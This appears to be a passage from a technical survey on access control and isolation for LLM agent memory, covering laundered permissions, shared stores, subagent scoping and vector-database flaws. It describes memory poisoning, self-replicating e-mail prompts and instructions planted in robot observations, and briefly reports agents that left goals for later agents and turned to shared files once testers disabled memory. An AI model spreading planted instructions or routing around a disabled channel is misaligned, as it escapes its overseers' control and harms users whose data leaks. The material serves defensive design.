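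In one of their examples, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The list doesn't authorize any spending, but the agent stores its wording in memory. When someone requests $6,000 of reception refreshments, the agent places the order, even though the manager's permission now covers only lunches.

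The experiments covered procurement, cybersecurity and finance. One model updated a memory of current permissions as messages arrived, and a second model used only that memory to decide whether to permit requests. A hidden record of the true permissions showed which requests were unauthorised. When the memory consisted of structured records, the second model permitted 25.9% of the unauthorised requests in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance.

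The second model nearly always relied on the memory. In a follow-up test on false permissions, it carried out the unauthorised action in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the memory with the true permissions, it did so in one of 390 trials. The fault was therefore in the memory, and even a more careful model would have had no evidence of the error when it acted.

In procurement and finance, the main cause of false permissions was a later message that repeated an old permission. Adding two such messages to otherwise identical procurement histories raised the rate of false permissions from 0.5% to 17.5%. The agent's own log also caused errors. When the researchers added its past decisions to the history, the memory model created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with four when the added lines contained nothing about decisions.

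### Why the right source can still give the wrong permission

Cerruti and colleagues also tried filtering by source, keeping a permission record only if every message it cited came from someone entitled to grant permissions.

| Area | Unauthorised actions, before → after | Legitimate actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 26.7% → 7.0% | 96.2% → 12.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 10.5% → 10.5% | 88.4% → 88.4% |
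| Finance | 45.8% → 1.2% | 98.8% → 28.0% |
| All requests | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |

Legitimate actions fell sharply because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague's message. The filtered memory still permitted 149 of 2,772 unauthorised requests, down from 642. Almost all of the 149 were in cybersecurity, where every record cited an acceptable source.

In a typical cybersecurity failure, a duty officer withdrew permission to change one machine and granted it for another. The memory model interpreted the message correctly, but its update was malformed or too long to save, so the old permission stayed in memory. Its origin label was correct, because the duty officer had granted that permission, but the permission was no longer in force.

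A stored permission can justify an action only if the right person granted it, the memory states its terms correctly, and it is still in force. An origin label covers only the first condition. Suppose a manager at the imaginary company lets the support agent refund up to $200 until the end of March. The agent's note could leave out the date, or the manager could lower the limit to $50 a week later. In both cases, the note's origin would still be the manager. TMA-NM would also let a $150 refund through, because it checks for values from untrusted memory and there are none.

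Rebuilding the memory from the full history every few updates cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 4.9% and slightly increased legitimate ones. But the benefit depended on when the rebuild happened. In one set of procurement cases, the unauthorised rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came last and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. Telling the memory model to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted helped in procurement and finance, but in cybersecurity it caused more failed updates and nearly doubled unauthorised actions.

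### Which decisions can rest on a label

A low label is a good enough reason to refuse an action. A high label is not enough to approve one if the permission might have changed or the note might misstate it. For the support agent, the division could look like this:

| Decision | What the label can settle | What needs a fresh check |
|---|---|---|
| Quote a note and name its source | Where the statement came from | Whether it is true, if the customer will rely on it |
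| Stop a customer's message from triggering a payment | The refusal | Nothing |
| Offer store credit because a customer asked for it | That the customer made the request | Whether they have changed their mind |
| Send a refund to a new card | That the card number needs support | The payment system, or a person's approval of this refund |
| Use a manager's refund limit | That the manager set a limit | The current limit, its scope and its expiry date |

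Just before paying a refund, the software should check the limit in the system that holds the real permission. The agent's memory can store the approval's reference number to make the lookup easier, but the approval's terms should come from that system. Cerruti and colleagues didn't test a live lookup, but their experiment with corrected memories suggests that one would work, since it would supply the same information.

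Some permissions exist only in a conversation. For these, *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) requires the program that authorises actions to read the user's complete messages in order, not a summary. The paper also proves a limit on how well such a program could distinguish a laundered record from a legitimate one by its text alone.

If no system or message settles the question, a person has to decide. In *PerMIT* (2026), the user sees the exact stored text and approves it for one tool. The system then creates a new, trusted entry and leaves the original untrusted, so nobody needs the right to raise an existing entry's label. This depends on the user reading carefully, as with the e-mails that Copilot drafts. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Louck measured how carefully people read when they receive many requests.

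## Separate stores for each agent and controlled sharing between them

Origin labels limit what the payroll agent may do with a customer's words. A company can also keep those words from reaching the payroll agent by giving each agent its own store and sharing only some entries between stores.

### What each boundary leaves mixed

A company can separate memories by user, agent, session or task. Suppose the support agent has served 1,000 customers and saved ten notes about each. The table shows what happens when a customer returns.

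| One store for each | Notes the new conversation can search | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10,000 | The agent may use one customer's notes to answer another |
| Customer of that agent | 10 | The agent can't reuse a solution it found for someone else |
| Session | None from earlier conversations | The agent forgets that the customer prefers store credit |
| Task, such as one refund | None from other tasks | The agent may ask for the same details twice |

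Giving each agent its own store keeps customers' messages away from the payroll agent, but it doesn't keep one customer's data from another, because the same support agent talks to all of them. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, has this gap because it filters every search by the agent's identifier. According to its security analysis, a caller with the right identifier can extract everything the agent has stored. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent saves one member's crystallography methods in a shared playbook, then reveals unpublished work when it summarises the playbook for a colleague.

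A store for each user leaves a different gap if several agents share it. When a support worker at the imaginary company uses both agents, the support agent could retrieve what the worker told the payroll agent about a wage deduction.

The company can separate notes by both agent and customer by labelling each note with both and having the server filter every search on both labels. Each private note belongs to one agent and one customer, so this takes no extra copies. The separation holds only if every search path applies both filters. AgentMemory, a memory product, failed a test of isolation between users in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), and according to a later bug report, its shared search function left out the agent filter.

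### Following the arrows

To see how far a harm can spread, draw a point for each person, agent and store. Draw an arrow from each agent to the stores it writes to, and from each store to the agents that read it. People have arrows to the agents they write to, and agents have arrows to the people they answer. Then define

reach(x) = every point that can be reached from x by following the arrows

Poison that enters at x can affect only the agents in reach(x). An agent that has read a secret can repeat it wherever that agent writes, so a secret held at x can spread through reach(x) but no further.

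With separate stores, the imaginary company has two unconnected paths:

customers → support agent → support notes → support agent → customers

staff → payroll agent → payroll notes → payroll agent → staff

The 200 company documents that both agents read don't connect the paths, because neither agent may write to them.

Now suppose the company adds a store of support summaries, so that the payroll agent can work out bonuses for support workers.

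| Arrangement | Agents that a customer's poison can reach | People whom payroll data can reach |
|---|---|---|
| No shared store | Support agent | Staff who use the payroll agent |
| Support agent writes summaries, payroll agent reads them | Both agents | Staff who use the payroll agent |
| Both agents read and write the summaries | Both agents | Those staff and all customers |

In the one-way arrangement, a customer can plant an instruction that the payroll agent later reads, but salaries cannot leak back through the summaries. To extract them, the attacker needs another channel, such as an e-mail tool that the payroll agent can use. When both agents can write, a single note from the payroll agent can reveal a salary to a customer.

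The payroll agent may not need the text. If bonuses depend on how many cases each worker closed, a program could count the cases and pass on one number per worker, which couldn't carry an instruction even if it were wrong.

The number of connections between agents grows quickly with the size of the group sharing a store. If 20 agents read and write one pool, text can pass directly between 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of agents. Splitting them into four separate teams of five reduces this to 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 pairs. If two teams of five share an agent, poisoned text that starts in either team can reach nine agents instead of five.

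An arrow shows only that something can spread. In the MemoryDojo experiments, agents often retrieved a poisoned entry without acting on it. But even a small chance of spreading grows with repeated use. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of copying a poisoned entry during each task, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 tasks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) adds that undoing the damage is much harder once the poison is in shared memory.

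### Routes outside the stores

A diagram that shows only the memory stores can omit important paths by which poisoned content spreads between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants that have private memories and no direct way to communicate. A poisoned document enters one assistant's memory, and the assistant reproduces the poison in a document it writes. When another user's assistant reads that document, the poison can enter its memory and spread in the same way.

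Attacks can also spread between agents by e-mail. Lin and colleagues describe self-replicating prompts that make an e-mail assistant send the attacker's text to its user's contacts, whose assistants then ingest it. They also cite tests in which agents wrote down goals for later agents to pursue. When the testers disabled the memory function, some agents used shared files instead.

The imaginary company would therefore have to draw arrows for shared folders, mailboxes and tools as well as for its vector stores. If the support agent can save a report in a folder that the payroll agent searches, the two are connected even though their memories are separate.

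### Experiments on spread between agents

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Men and colleagues as finding that poison spreads more easily through shared memory than through independent memories.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) compared shared and separate model calls for two robots, Alice and Bob. By default, one call planned the actions of both. An instruction planted only in Alice's observations affected Bob in three of five runs in one test and in all five in another. Giving each robot its own call stopped this spread, although both robots could still see a combined memory. Separate calls didn't protect a robot whose own observations contained the instruction. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that when two users' text goes into the same model call, one user's text can affect what the model does for the other, even if their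 stores are separate.

Habits can also pass between agents through a store that contains no malicious text. In *Memory Contagion*, Zewen Liu (2026) tested this with an evaluator that preferred long answers. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and the evaluator chose which to store. A second agent retrieved the stored answers while answering new questions. Liu measured how far its scores differed from those of an agent that used an unbiased store.

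With the model DeepSeek V4-Chat, the difference was 13.18 when the store kept the records intact and 2.03 when a language model merged similar records into summaries. The difference was zero with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that appeal to authority didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs.

*Always-On Agents* overstates this result by describing it as contagion with no safe threshold. The smallest biased share that Zewen Liu tested was 20% of the memories, and the confirmed effect occurred in only one older model.

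### Contamination without an attacker

Sharing can also cause errors when everyone acts in good faith. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition, so another user who later asks the same question but means the calendar year gets the wrong count.

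The team wrote 34 such conventions, paired each with up to three related tasks for a later user, and ran every pair three times with GPT-4o. One agent answered questions about two sets of hospital records by writing code, and all its users shared a memory of past questions and solutions. The other worked in a Slack workspace, where the whole conversation history carried over between users. The researchers kept only tasks that the agent could solve without the convention in memory. They also tested a filter in which a language model removed personal conventions before saving anything.

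| Data | Later tasks contaminated | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital records | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU hospital records | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack conversations | 57.4% | 6% |

The filter worked well on Slack because the conventions there were sentences it could delete. In the hospital agent's memory, it removed a sentence about rounding costs but left the rounding command in the stored code, which the agent then copied. Habits that shaped a whole solution, such as the order of table joins, were the hardest to remove. The filter cut this kind of contamination only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU.

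Users may not notice these errors. In the unfiltered eICU tests, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and only 2% were missing answers.

The rates don't measure how often this happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose closely related tasks. But read and write permissions would not have prevented any of these errors, since every user was allowed to use the shared memory. A separate memory for each user would have blocked this route.

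### What separation loses

Complete separation also keeps agents from reusing what they learn. If one customer's case teaches a support agent that a courier's tracking page is out of date on Mondays, an agent with a separate store for each customer has to relearn this for every other customer. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* says current frameworks either share everything and leak private information, or share nothing and prevent agents from learning from one another. Gao and Zhang (2024), in *INMS*, argue for a common pool of memories, and *AIM* (2026) cites their work as evidence that such a pool improves question answering across agents.

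*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) measures both sides of this trade-off in 265 workplace scenarios. In each scenario, several people hold facts that bear on one decision, such as who should take on a piece of work. Each fact has labels for whether the decision needs it and who may know it. For example, a scheduler needs to know that a colleague is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the colleague has a medical appointment. Everyone cooperates, and every decision can be made without revealing anything private.

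The table gives the results for Claude Fable 5.1 without a persistent memory.

| Arrangement | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions | Unsuitable facts shared | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with everyone's data | 98.7% | 83.3% | 40.3% | 100%, by definition |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 82.9% | 71.2% | 18.1% | 13.0% |
| One agent per user, sending direct messages | 67.5% | 71.1% | 11.4% | 10.2% |

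Dividing the data among agents reduced leaks, but the agents then missed facts they were entitled to use. The 100% exposure figure follows from the researchers' definition, which counted every hidden fact as exposed because all users talk to the same agent.

In a further test using GPT-5.6 Sol, each user's agent had a private memory and access to a shared one. The share of needed facts that the agents gathered rose by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. But the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong users also rose, from between 14.9% and 28.0% to between 35.6% and 50.0%. The agents sent each other fewer messages and put private facts in the shared memory, where any agent could read them.

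That store had no permission check, so the model alone decided which facts belonged there. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) found little leakage in its tests of shared memory, but warns against using it without access control and a privacy review. It also calls for getting users' consent and letting them inspect and delete what the system has learned from them.

### Private and shared tiers

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a system both private and shared memories and lets permissions change over time. It represents the permissions as graphs that link users, agents and resources. In the imaginary company, one link might let the finance director use the payroll agent, and another might let that agent read the support summaries. Removing the second link would end the agent's access to the summaries without deleting them.

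Each memory also has a permanent record of its origin. Permission links alone don't control what happens after an agent reads an entry and writes its contents elsewhere, but the record lets the system trace the new entry back to a restricted source.

Other designs restrict what enters the shared tier. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) shares task settings, generated code and version history but never conversation transcripts. Owners control a shared workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it with their own data but not change the original. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the decision about which memories become shared and lasting from the decision about who may read them. The support agent's lesson about the courier's tracking page could go into the shared tier while the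 customer's name and order stay private.

### Testing scopes on a running service

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger et al., 2026) tests scoped sharing on MemClaw, a memory service built by the same group. An entry's scope can be a single agent, a fleet (a team of agents) or a whole tenant. The service should return an entry only to agents within its scope.

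The test had four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet saved two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. Each of the 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, for a total of 192 searches. The rules allowed 28 of these and forbade the other 164.

Although each search specified the agent's own fleet, 72 of the 164 forbidden searches returned the secret. Only 20 of the 164 involved an agent looking for a fleet mate's private entry, so at least 52 leaks must have crossed a fleet boundary. This is hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, where 80 searches by agents outside the fleet leaked nothing. The service failed to return the secret in four of the 28 permitted searches.

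Agents could also fetch an entry directly by its identifier. The service identified the agent making the request but checked only whether the entry belonged to the same tenant, so an agent without permission to read across fleets could fetch another fleet's entry. The operators fixed this within a day. In a repeat test, the service refused all 36 forbidden fetches and allowed all 48 permitted ones. The test did not cover the leaking searches.

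Tracing worked better. The researchers built 50 chains of four memories, each derived from the one before, and recovered every chain and the correct writer of each memory. A company could use such chains to find the entries derived from a poisoned one.

Correcting shared facts was less reliable. The service marked the older of two contradictory facts as outdated in all 90 cases where both entered the store. But a filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 writes before the service could compare them. A correction often repeats the old sentence with one word changed, so it can look like a duplicate.

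### What GateMem measures

Even a complete scope check needs rules to apply, and in many workplaces the rules emerge in conversation. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent with a shared memory can follow such rules. The benchmark has 91 long episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 questions at points the agent can't predict. In a medical episode, for example, a relative may ask about appointment times but not test results. Facts, permissions and requests for deletion change during an episode.

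The score combines three measures:

score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

U is the share of legitimate questions that the agent answers fully. A is the share of access tests it fails, either by leaking something or by giving neither a refusal nor a redacted answer. F is the same failure rate for information that someone asked it to delete. An agent scores zero if it refuses everything or always leaks.

The table gives results for GPT-5.4, in percent.

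| Method | Medical: U | Medical: A | Medical: score | Office: U | Office: A | Office: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the model's input | 91.4 | 10.4 | 80.1 | 89.6 | 33.9 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary search | 64.8 | 25.0 | 44.7 | 74.0 | 29.8 | 47.0 |
| Search with policy information | 37.1 | 10.9 | 31.8 | 76.0 | 19.9 | 57.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.1 | 28.1 | 25.8 | 40.3 | 16.4 | 28.8 |

Adding information about the requester and the access policy made search safer in both the medical and office episodes. It reduced access failures in the office episodes without losing useful answers, but it made the agent much less useful in the medical episodes, because the search missed evidence or the model refused people who were entitled to an answer.

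Putting the whole history in the input often gave the best score, but the input then includes every secret and the system relies on the model to withhold the right ones. This does not replace a permission check, and a long-lived company memory may not fit in the input.

Many leaks came from indirect questions. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, a relative asked whether a patient had the dermatology chart or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. The Mem0 agent labelled its answer redacted but confirmed that it was dermatology. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so current agents may have different failure rates, but Gupta and colleagues also found leaks with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra.

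### Binding each memory to its audience

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Sibo Liu, 2026) takes the decision away from the model. The design is for a personal assistant that talks with its owner and other people, but a company could adapt it. Each entry has an audience, normally everyone present when the assistant recorded it. The owner belongs to every audience.

Let V be the set of people and agents present in the current conversation. An entry m may enter the model's input only if it is still valid and

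V ⊆ A, for at least one audience A authorised for m

In other words, everyone present must belong to the same authorised audience.

A finance director's AI assistant might record one fact in a conversation with a clerk and a manager, and another in a conversation with the manager alone. When the clerk later writes to the assistant, the first fact is allowed in the model's input, but the second is not. If each session had a separate store, neither fact would be available in the clerk's new session, even though the clerk was present for the first.

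If the system can't identify who is present, it uses only public entries. It also doesn't save a fact if it can't identify who was present when the fact came up.

The owner can add another audience to an entry, but the system checks each audience separately. If the director lets the clerk see the manager's fact, the assistant may use it with either of them alone. It may not use the fact when both are present, because neither audience contains both people. If the system merged the two audiences, the assistant could discuss the fact with both people together, which the director never approved.

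Summaries need their own rule because they can mix facts from several audiences. Where possible, the system writes a separate summary for each audience. A summary that it can't divide gets the intersection:

audience(summary) = ⋂ audience(s), over every source s

If the assistant combines the director's two facts into a summary, only the director and the manager can read it. The clerk can still read the first fact separately. If the sources are incomplete, the system either doesn't create the summary or doesn't use it. *MAP-Graph* (2026) also gives a derived memory the intersection of its sources' permissions.

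The rule also covers what the assistant repeats. Everyone in the conversation belongs to an authorised audience of every entry the model has read, and the audience for anything it saves is the people present at the time. Each new arrow in the spread graph therefore leads only to people who were already entitled to the information.

For the support agent, the company would take the owner's place. A note about one customer would have that customer and the company as its audience, so it couldn't enter another customer's conversation. But a summary of three customers' cases would have only the company as its audience, so the agent couldn't use the lesson about the courier's tracking page in customer conversations until someone approved it for wider use.

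### What 10,000 histories showed

Sibo Liu tested the design on 10,000 computer-generated histories of group conversations. Each history had questions whose answers the people present were allowed to know, and up to eight distracting facts about other people. The search ranked entries by keywords and returned five.

Two versions of the design, one with ordinary tables and one with a graph of relationships, assembled 200,000 model inputs, none of which contained a forbidden entry. Search without permission checks put forbidden entries into 82% of the model inputs it assembled.

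| Method | Recall@5 for permitted entries |
|---|---|
| Search without permissions | 0.674 |
| Separate store for each session | 0.740 |
| Search the 20 nearest entries, then filter | 0.972 |
| Audience check before ranking | 0.972 |

The zero leakage follows from the rule as long as the software applies it correctly, and the other methods with a boundary or a filter also leaked nothing. The recall results are more informative. The audience check's recall of permitted entries was 0.233 higher than that of session stores. It also had higher recall than search without permissions, because other people's facts no longer took up places in the results. On one type of question, adding eight distracting facts cut the recall of unrestricted search from 0.974 to 0.616 but did not change the audience check's recall.

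Filtering afterwards did equally well because eight distractors could never fill 20 places, as forbidden entries could in a large company store.

Search without permissions produced seven answers out of 9,984 that attributed one person's fact to another, while each version of the audience check produced none in nearly 10,000. Seven cases were too few for the study's planned test, so it couldn't confirm the hypothesis that the audience check reduces these errors. An unplanned test favoured the audience check (p = 0.0078), but it can't replace the planned one.

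The experiment used no embeddings, so it doesn't show how an approximate vector index would affect recall. Hidden text still influenced the keyword statistics, the kind of side channel that Espiritu and Cash exploited. The guarantee depends on identifying everyone correctly and sending every read through the check. Poisoned text can't give more people access to itself, but it can still mislead those who already have access, so the company also needs integrity labels.

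### What a subagent should inherit

Agents often start subagents to do parts of a task, which creates connections that a check on the database can miss. Suppose the finance director asks the payroll agent whether an employee received the right overtime pay for public holidays. The agent starts one subagent to read the employee's twelve payslips and another to look up the holidays on a website.

How much the payslip subagent can see depends on what its parent hands over.

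| What the subagent receives | What it can read |
|---|---|
| A copy of the parent's input | Everything the parent has already loaded, with no new permission check |
| The parent's login | 2,000 chunks |
| The rights that the parent and the director share | 2,000 chunks |
| Rights for this task only | 12 payslips |

Intersected rights don't help here, because the director may read everything the payroll agent may. A third condition limits access further:

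reachable = readable(parent) ∩ readable(user) ∩ needed(task)

A fixed program should set the last term, because a test by Gupta and colleagues suggests that leaving the choice to the parent's model is risky. When GPT-5.6 Sol gathered facts for a decision, it included only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to facts it needed and 42.9% of the facts that only looked relevant. A parent that writes its own handover could make the same mistake, for example by explaining that an employee's overtime fell because of an illness.

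The website subagent needs only the country and the year. Without access to payslips or the parent's memory, it has no payroll data to send out, even if the website contains a malicious instruction. The payslip subagent needs no access to the web.

The results need limits too, because they carry information back to the parent. The website subagent could return a list of dates in a fixed format, which a program checks before the parent's model reads it. Each subagent can keep working notes in a temporary store that the system deletes when the task ends. The parent should save only the dates and the overtime total in its own memory. Saving both subagents' full transcripts would put the website's text and the employee's payslips back in the same store.

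## Permissions in running systems: product features, outdated copies and known failures

Some databases can restrict a subagent's login to individual entries, such as twelve payslips. Others can only restrict it to a large group of entries, so the application has to narrow each search itself.

### What six databases enforce

Many vector databases group entries into named sets called collections, much like tables in a relational database. A collection can hold entries from one tenant or many. The table compares six widely used systems.

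| System | Smallest unit a login can cover | Separate read and write rights | What applies the tenant filter in a shared collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL with pgvector | Row | Yes | Database, once row-level security is on |
| Elasticsearch | Document, or a field within one | Yes | Database, if the role has a document rule |
| Weaviate | Tenant within a collection | Yes | Database |
| Milvus | Collection | Yes | Application |
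| Qdrant | Collection | Yes | Application |
| Pinecone | Project, which can hold several indexes | Yes | Application |

PostgreSQL supports separate row-level rules for reading, inserting, updating and deleting. But table owners and superusers bypass these rules by default, so an agent should not log in as either. If all users share one database login, the application must identify the user behind each query to the database. If it identifies the wrong user, the database applies that user's permissions.

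Elasticsearch can restrict access to individual fields, according to Elastic's *RAG & RBAC integration*. A company could let an agent read a payslip's date but not its amount, for example. It would also have to hide the payslip's embedding, because an attacker may be able to turn the embedding back into text.

Weaviate's *RBAC Overview* describes roles that a company can limit to certain tenants. *Multi-tenancy operations*, also from Weaviate, explains that each tenant's entries are in a separate shard, or part of the collection. The company could therefore make every customer a tenant. However, if the support agent uses one login for all 1,000 customers, that login must cover all 1,000 tenants, and the agent's software again selects which one to search. With a separate login for each customer, the database could restrict each search to that customer's tenant.

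Milvus can enforce access control between tenants or serve millions of them, but not both. Zilliz's *Implement Multi-tenancy*, a guide to a hosted version of Milvus, lists limits of 1,024 databases or 16,384 collections per cluster. Role-based access control works at both levels. Partition keys, which sort the entries in one collection by tenant, can handle millions of tenants, but roles don't apply to them. The imaginary company could give each of its 1,000 customers a collection, but a service with a million customers would have to rely on its application to add the right filter to each query. Zilliz's *Enabling Fine-Grained Access Control with Milvus Row-Level RBAC* describes using bitmap indexes to control access to single rows. These indexes speed up filtering, but the company still must make sure every query includes the filter.

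Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* describes keys that give read or read-write access to chosen collections. Each key needs a stated access level, because a key without one gives full control of the database. Anyone with the administrator's key can create new keys, so the agent's software shouldn't hold it.

Pinecone can separate tenants by namespace, a division within an index. In September, it raised the limit on its Enterprise plan to a million namespaces per index (Pinecone, 2026). But according to Pinecone's *Security overview*, the narrowest scope for an API key is a project, so a key that can read one customer's namespace can read every other namespace in the project. Older "pod-based" indexes don't support roles, and every project member can read and write the data in them.

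Weaviate and Pinecone both give a user the combined rights of all their roles, so an extra role can't restrict an agent. In Weaviate, setting a permission to "false" in one role doesn't stop another role from granting it.

The support agent needs permission to insert notes but not to change or delete them. PostgreSQL and Weaviate can grant that. Pinecone and Qdrant cover all three actions with one write permission, so the company would need a program between the agent and the database that accepts only new notes.

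### Copying permissions from a file share

Company documents often come from a system with its own permissions, such as Google Drive or SharePoint. A loading program can copy those permissions over in four steps.

1. It reads a file and the list of people and groups who may open it.
2. It splits the file into chunks and stores the list with every chunk. It can also store the list once and give each chunk the file's identifier.
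3. When someone searches, the software compares that person's identity and groups with the list.
4. The program regularly checks the source system for changes and updates its copy.

If a file has 40 chunks and each carries its own list of permitted readers, removing one reader takes 40 updates. A failure halfway through leaves 20 chunks open to someone who should have lost access to all 40. A single list per file needs only one update but adds a lookup to each search. Either way, the program has to copy group memberships too, because a clerk who leaves the payroll team may lose access without any change to a file's list.

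DataRobot's *ACL hydration* describes a product that copies permissions from Google Drive and SharePoint and stores them for each file. The copy can be about a minute behind the source. The product may take up to an hour to fully apply a new user's permissions, and the main effect of this delay is that the user misses documents they are entitled to see.

A delay in removing access is more dangerous. Suppose the clerk leaves payroll at 9:00 and the next copy arrives at 9:01. A person might ask one more question in that minute, but an agent running ten searches a second, with five chunks per search, could retrieve up to 3,000 results. That is more than the 2,000 chunks in the payroll agent's role, though many of the results would be repeats.

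If copying stops, DataRobot continues to apply the last permissions it retrieved. Administrators can monitor the copy's age, and DataRobot considers delays of ten minutes or more unacceptable. A company could use the same limit in its own software and refuse searches when the copy is too old. During an outage, this would block people whose permissions have been revoked, but it would also prevent other staff from getting answers.

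Files uploaded from a laptop have no source permissions to copy, and databases built before the company turned the feature on don't get these permissions automatically. The filter also works only if the application passes the user's identity token to the agent.

### Checking with a permission service instead

The application can instead ask an authorisation service at the time of each search. SpiceDB, an open-source service modelled on Google's internal permission system, stores relationships such as "Kim is a viewer of document 123". Maheshwar, who works for SpiceDB's maker, demonstrates this approach in *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC*. When Maheshwar first asked how many paid holidays Kim had, the model found the number in a document. After Maheshwar deleted Kim's relationship to that document, the model replied that it had no information about holidays.

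The search excluded the document because the software fetched a new list of Kim's documents after the change. If the software had reused the earlier list, the search would still have included the document.

A live check can also rely on outdated records. A company that manages permissions in its own application can write each change directly to the service that runs the check. For documents in Google Drive or SharePoint, a separate program still has to copy the permissions to that service, according to OpenFGA.

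| Where the search gets its permissions | How long a removed right can keep working |
|---|---|
| Copy of a file share's permissions | Until the next successful copy |
| Live check, with changes written directly to the service | Until the next check |
| Live check, with permissions copied from a file share | Until the next successful copy |
| Live list that the application fetched earlier and reused | Until the application fetches it again |

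Database keys can outlast a permission in the same way. A Qdrant key normally works until it expires. To cancel it sooner, a company can tie the key to an entry in the database, such as one that records the clerk's role as "payroll". Once someone changes that entry, Qdrant rejects the key. Replacing the administrator's key also works, but it cancels every other key signed with the old one.

### One database instead of two

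Permissions can also fall out of sync between a company's own systems if one database holds the embeddings and another holds the metadata. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared this split design with a unified one, using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. In the split design, the application searched a table of embeddings, looked up the metadata in a second table and merged the results. The unified design used a single query on one PostgreSQL table that held everything.

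| Measure | Split design | Unified design |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that leaked another tenant's data | 0.2% of 1,000 | 0% of 1,000 |
| Mean time during which the two parts disagreed | 3.54 ms | 0 ms |
| Median query time, similarity only | 0.92 ms | 0.91 ms |
| Median query time, with a date filter | 9.63 ms | 0.75 ms |
| Median query time, with tenant and category filters | 1.77 ms | 0.46 ms |

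The leakage rate corresponds to two queries and comes from faults that Budigi and Sirigiri simulated in the application's filter. It depends on how they set up those faults and doesn't measure how often real applications leak. They also simulated the split design, using two PostgreSQL tables instead of a separate product such as Pinecone or Qdrant. Two systems connected by a network could disagree for longer than 3.54 milliseconds, and the gap also grows when there are many writes.

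The consistency result is more general. If the database updates a document, its embedding and its permissions in one transaction, no search can use a partly updated record. But this doesn't shorten the delay before a change in Google Drive reaches the database. A one-minute delay is about 17,000 times as long as the gap Budigi and Sirigiri measured.

They also write that nobody can forget the filter in the unified design, but in the query they show, the application has to supply the tenant and permitted-user conditions. If it left them out, a unified database would leak data too. Row-level security would remove this risk, though hidden rows could still affect response times.

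For stores with hundreds of millions of documents, Budigi and Sirigiri recommend keeping recent and popular documents in PostgreSQL and moving older ones to a specialised vector database. The company would then have two systems to keep synchronised again.

### When the login check fails

Roles work only if the database first verifies who is making a request. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025) describes a flaw in the part of Milvus that receives requests. It let an attacker without a login bypass every authentication check and gain full administrative access, and so read, change or delete any data. CIRCL's *GHSA-mhjq-8c7m-3f7p* (2025) credits a team at ByteDance with discovering it. Versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 fixed the flaw. Companies that couldn't upgrade immediately could remove the sourceID header from requests, which suggests that Milvus trusted a value that any sender could supply.

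Three months later, GitLab's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026) reported another way into Milvus, through port 9091, its monitoring and management port. The port also allowed users to perform any data operation and control logins without authentication. A debugging function on the same port accepted a predictable default token. NVD's *CVE-2026-26190* classifies the problem as missing authentication for a critical function.

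A server can also be open without any bug. According to Qdrant, a self-hosted copy of its database accepts connections on every network interface and requires no key until an administrator sets one. Anyone on the internet may then be able to read and change its contents. Before version 1.20, Qdrant clusters also didn't check keys by default on the port their servers use to communicate with each other. This port is reachable wherever the public one is unless an administrator changes the setting.

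The Milvus flaws and an open Qdrant server are failures of authentication or network access, which occur before any role applies. Suppose the imaginary company had limited its support agent to a collection of 500 chunks. An attacker who used one of these openings wouldn't be bound by the support agent's role and could reach all 10,000 chunks, even if the company had limited the agent to 50.

Upgrades, required logins and firewalls address these failures directly. The company could also run payroll on a separate server, which helps if the attacker can reach only the support server. If both servers run the same faulty version on the same open network, the attacker can repeat the attack on the payroll server.

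### Deleting an entry from every copy

Suppose an administrator finds a poisoned note in the support agent's memory and deletes it. The text may still exist in several other places:

- Indexes for other roles may hold copies of the note.
- The agent may have written later notes based on it.
- The index files may still contain its embedding, as in the databases tested in *Ghost Vectors*.
- A cache may hold an answer that relied on it.
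- Backups still contain the note as it was.

The company can clear the whole cache, or it can store the identifiers of the entries each cached answer used, so that the administrator can delete only the affected answers.

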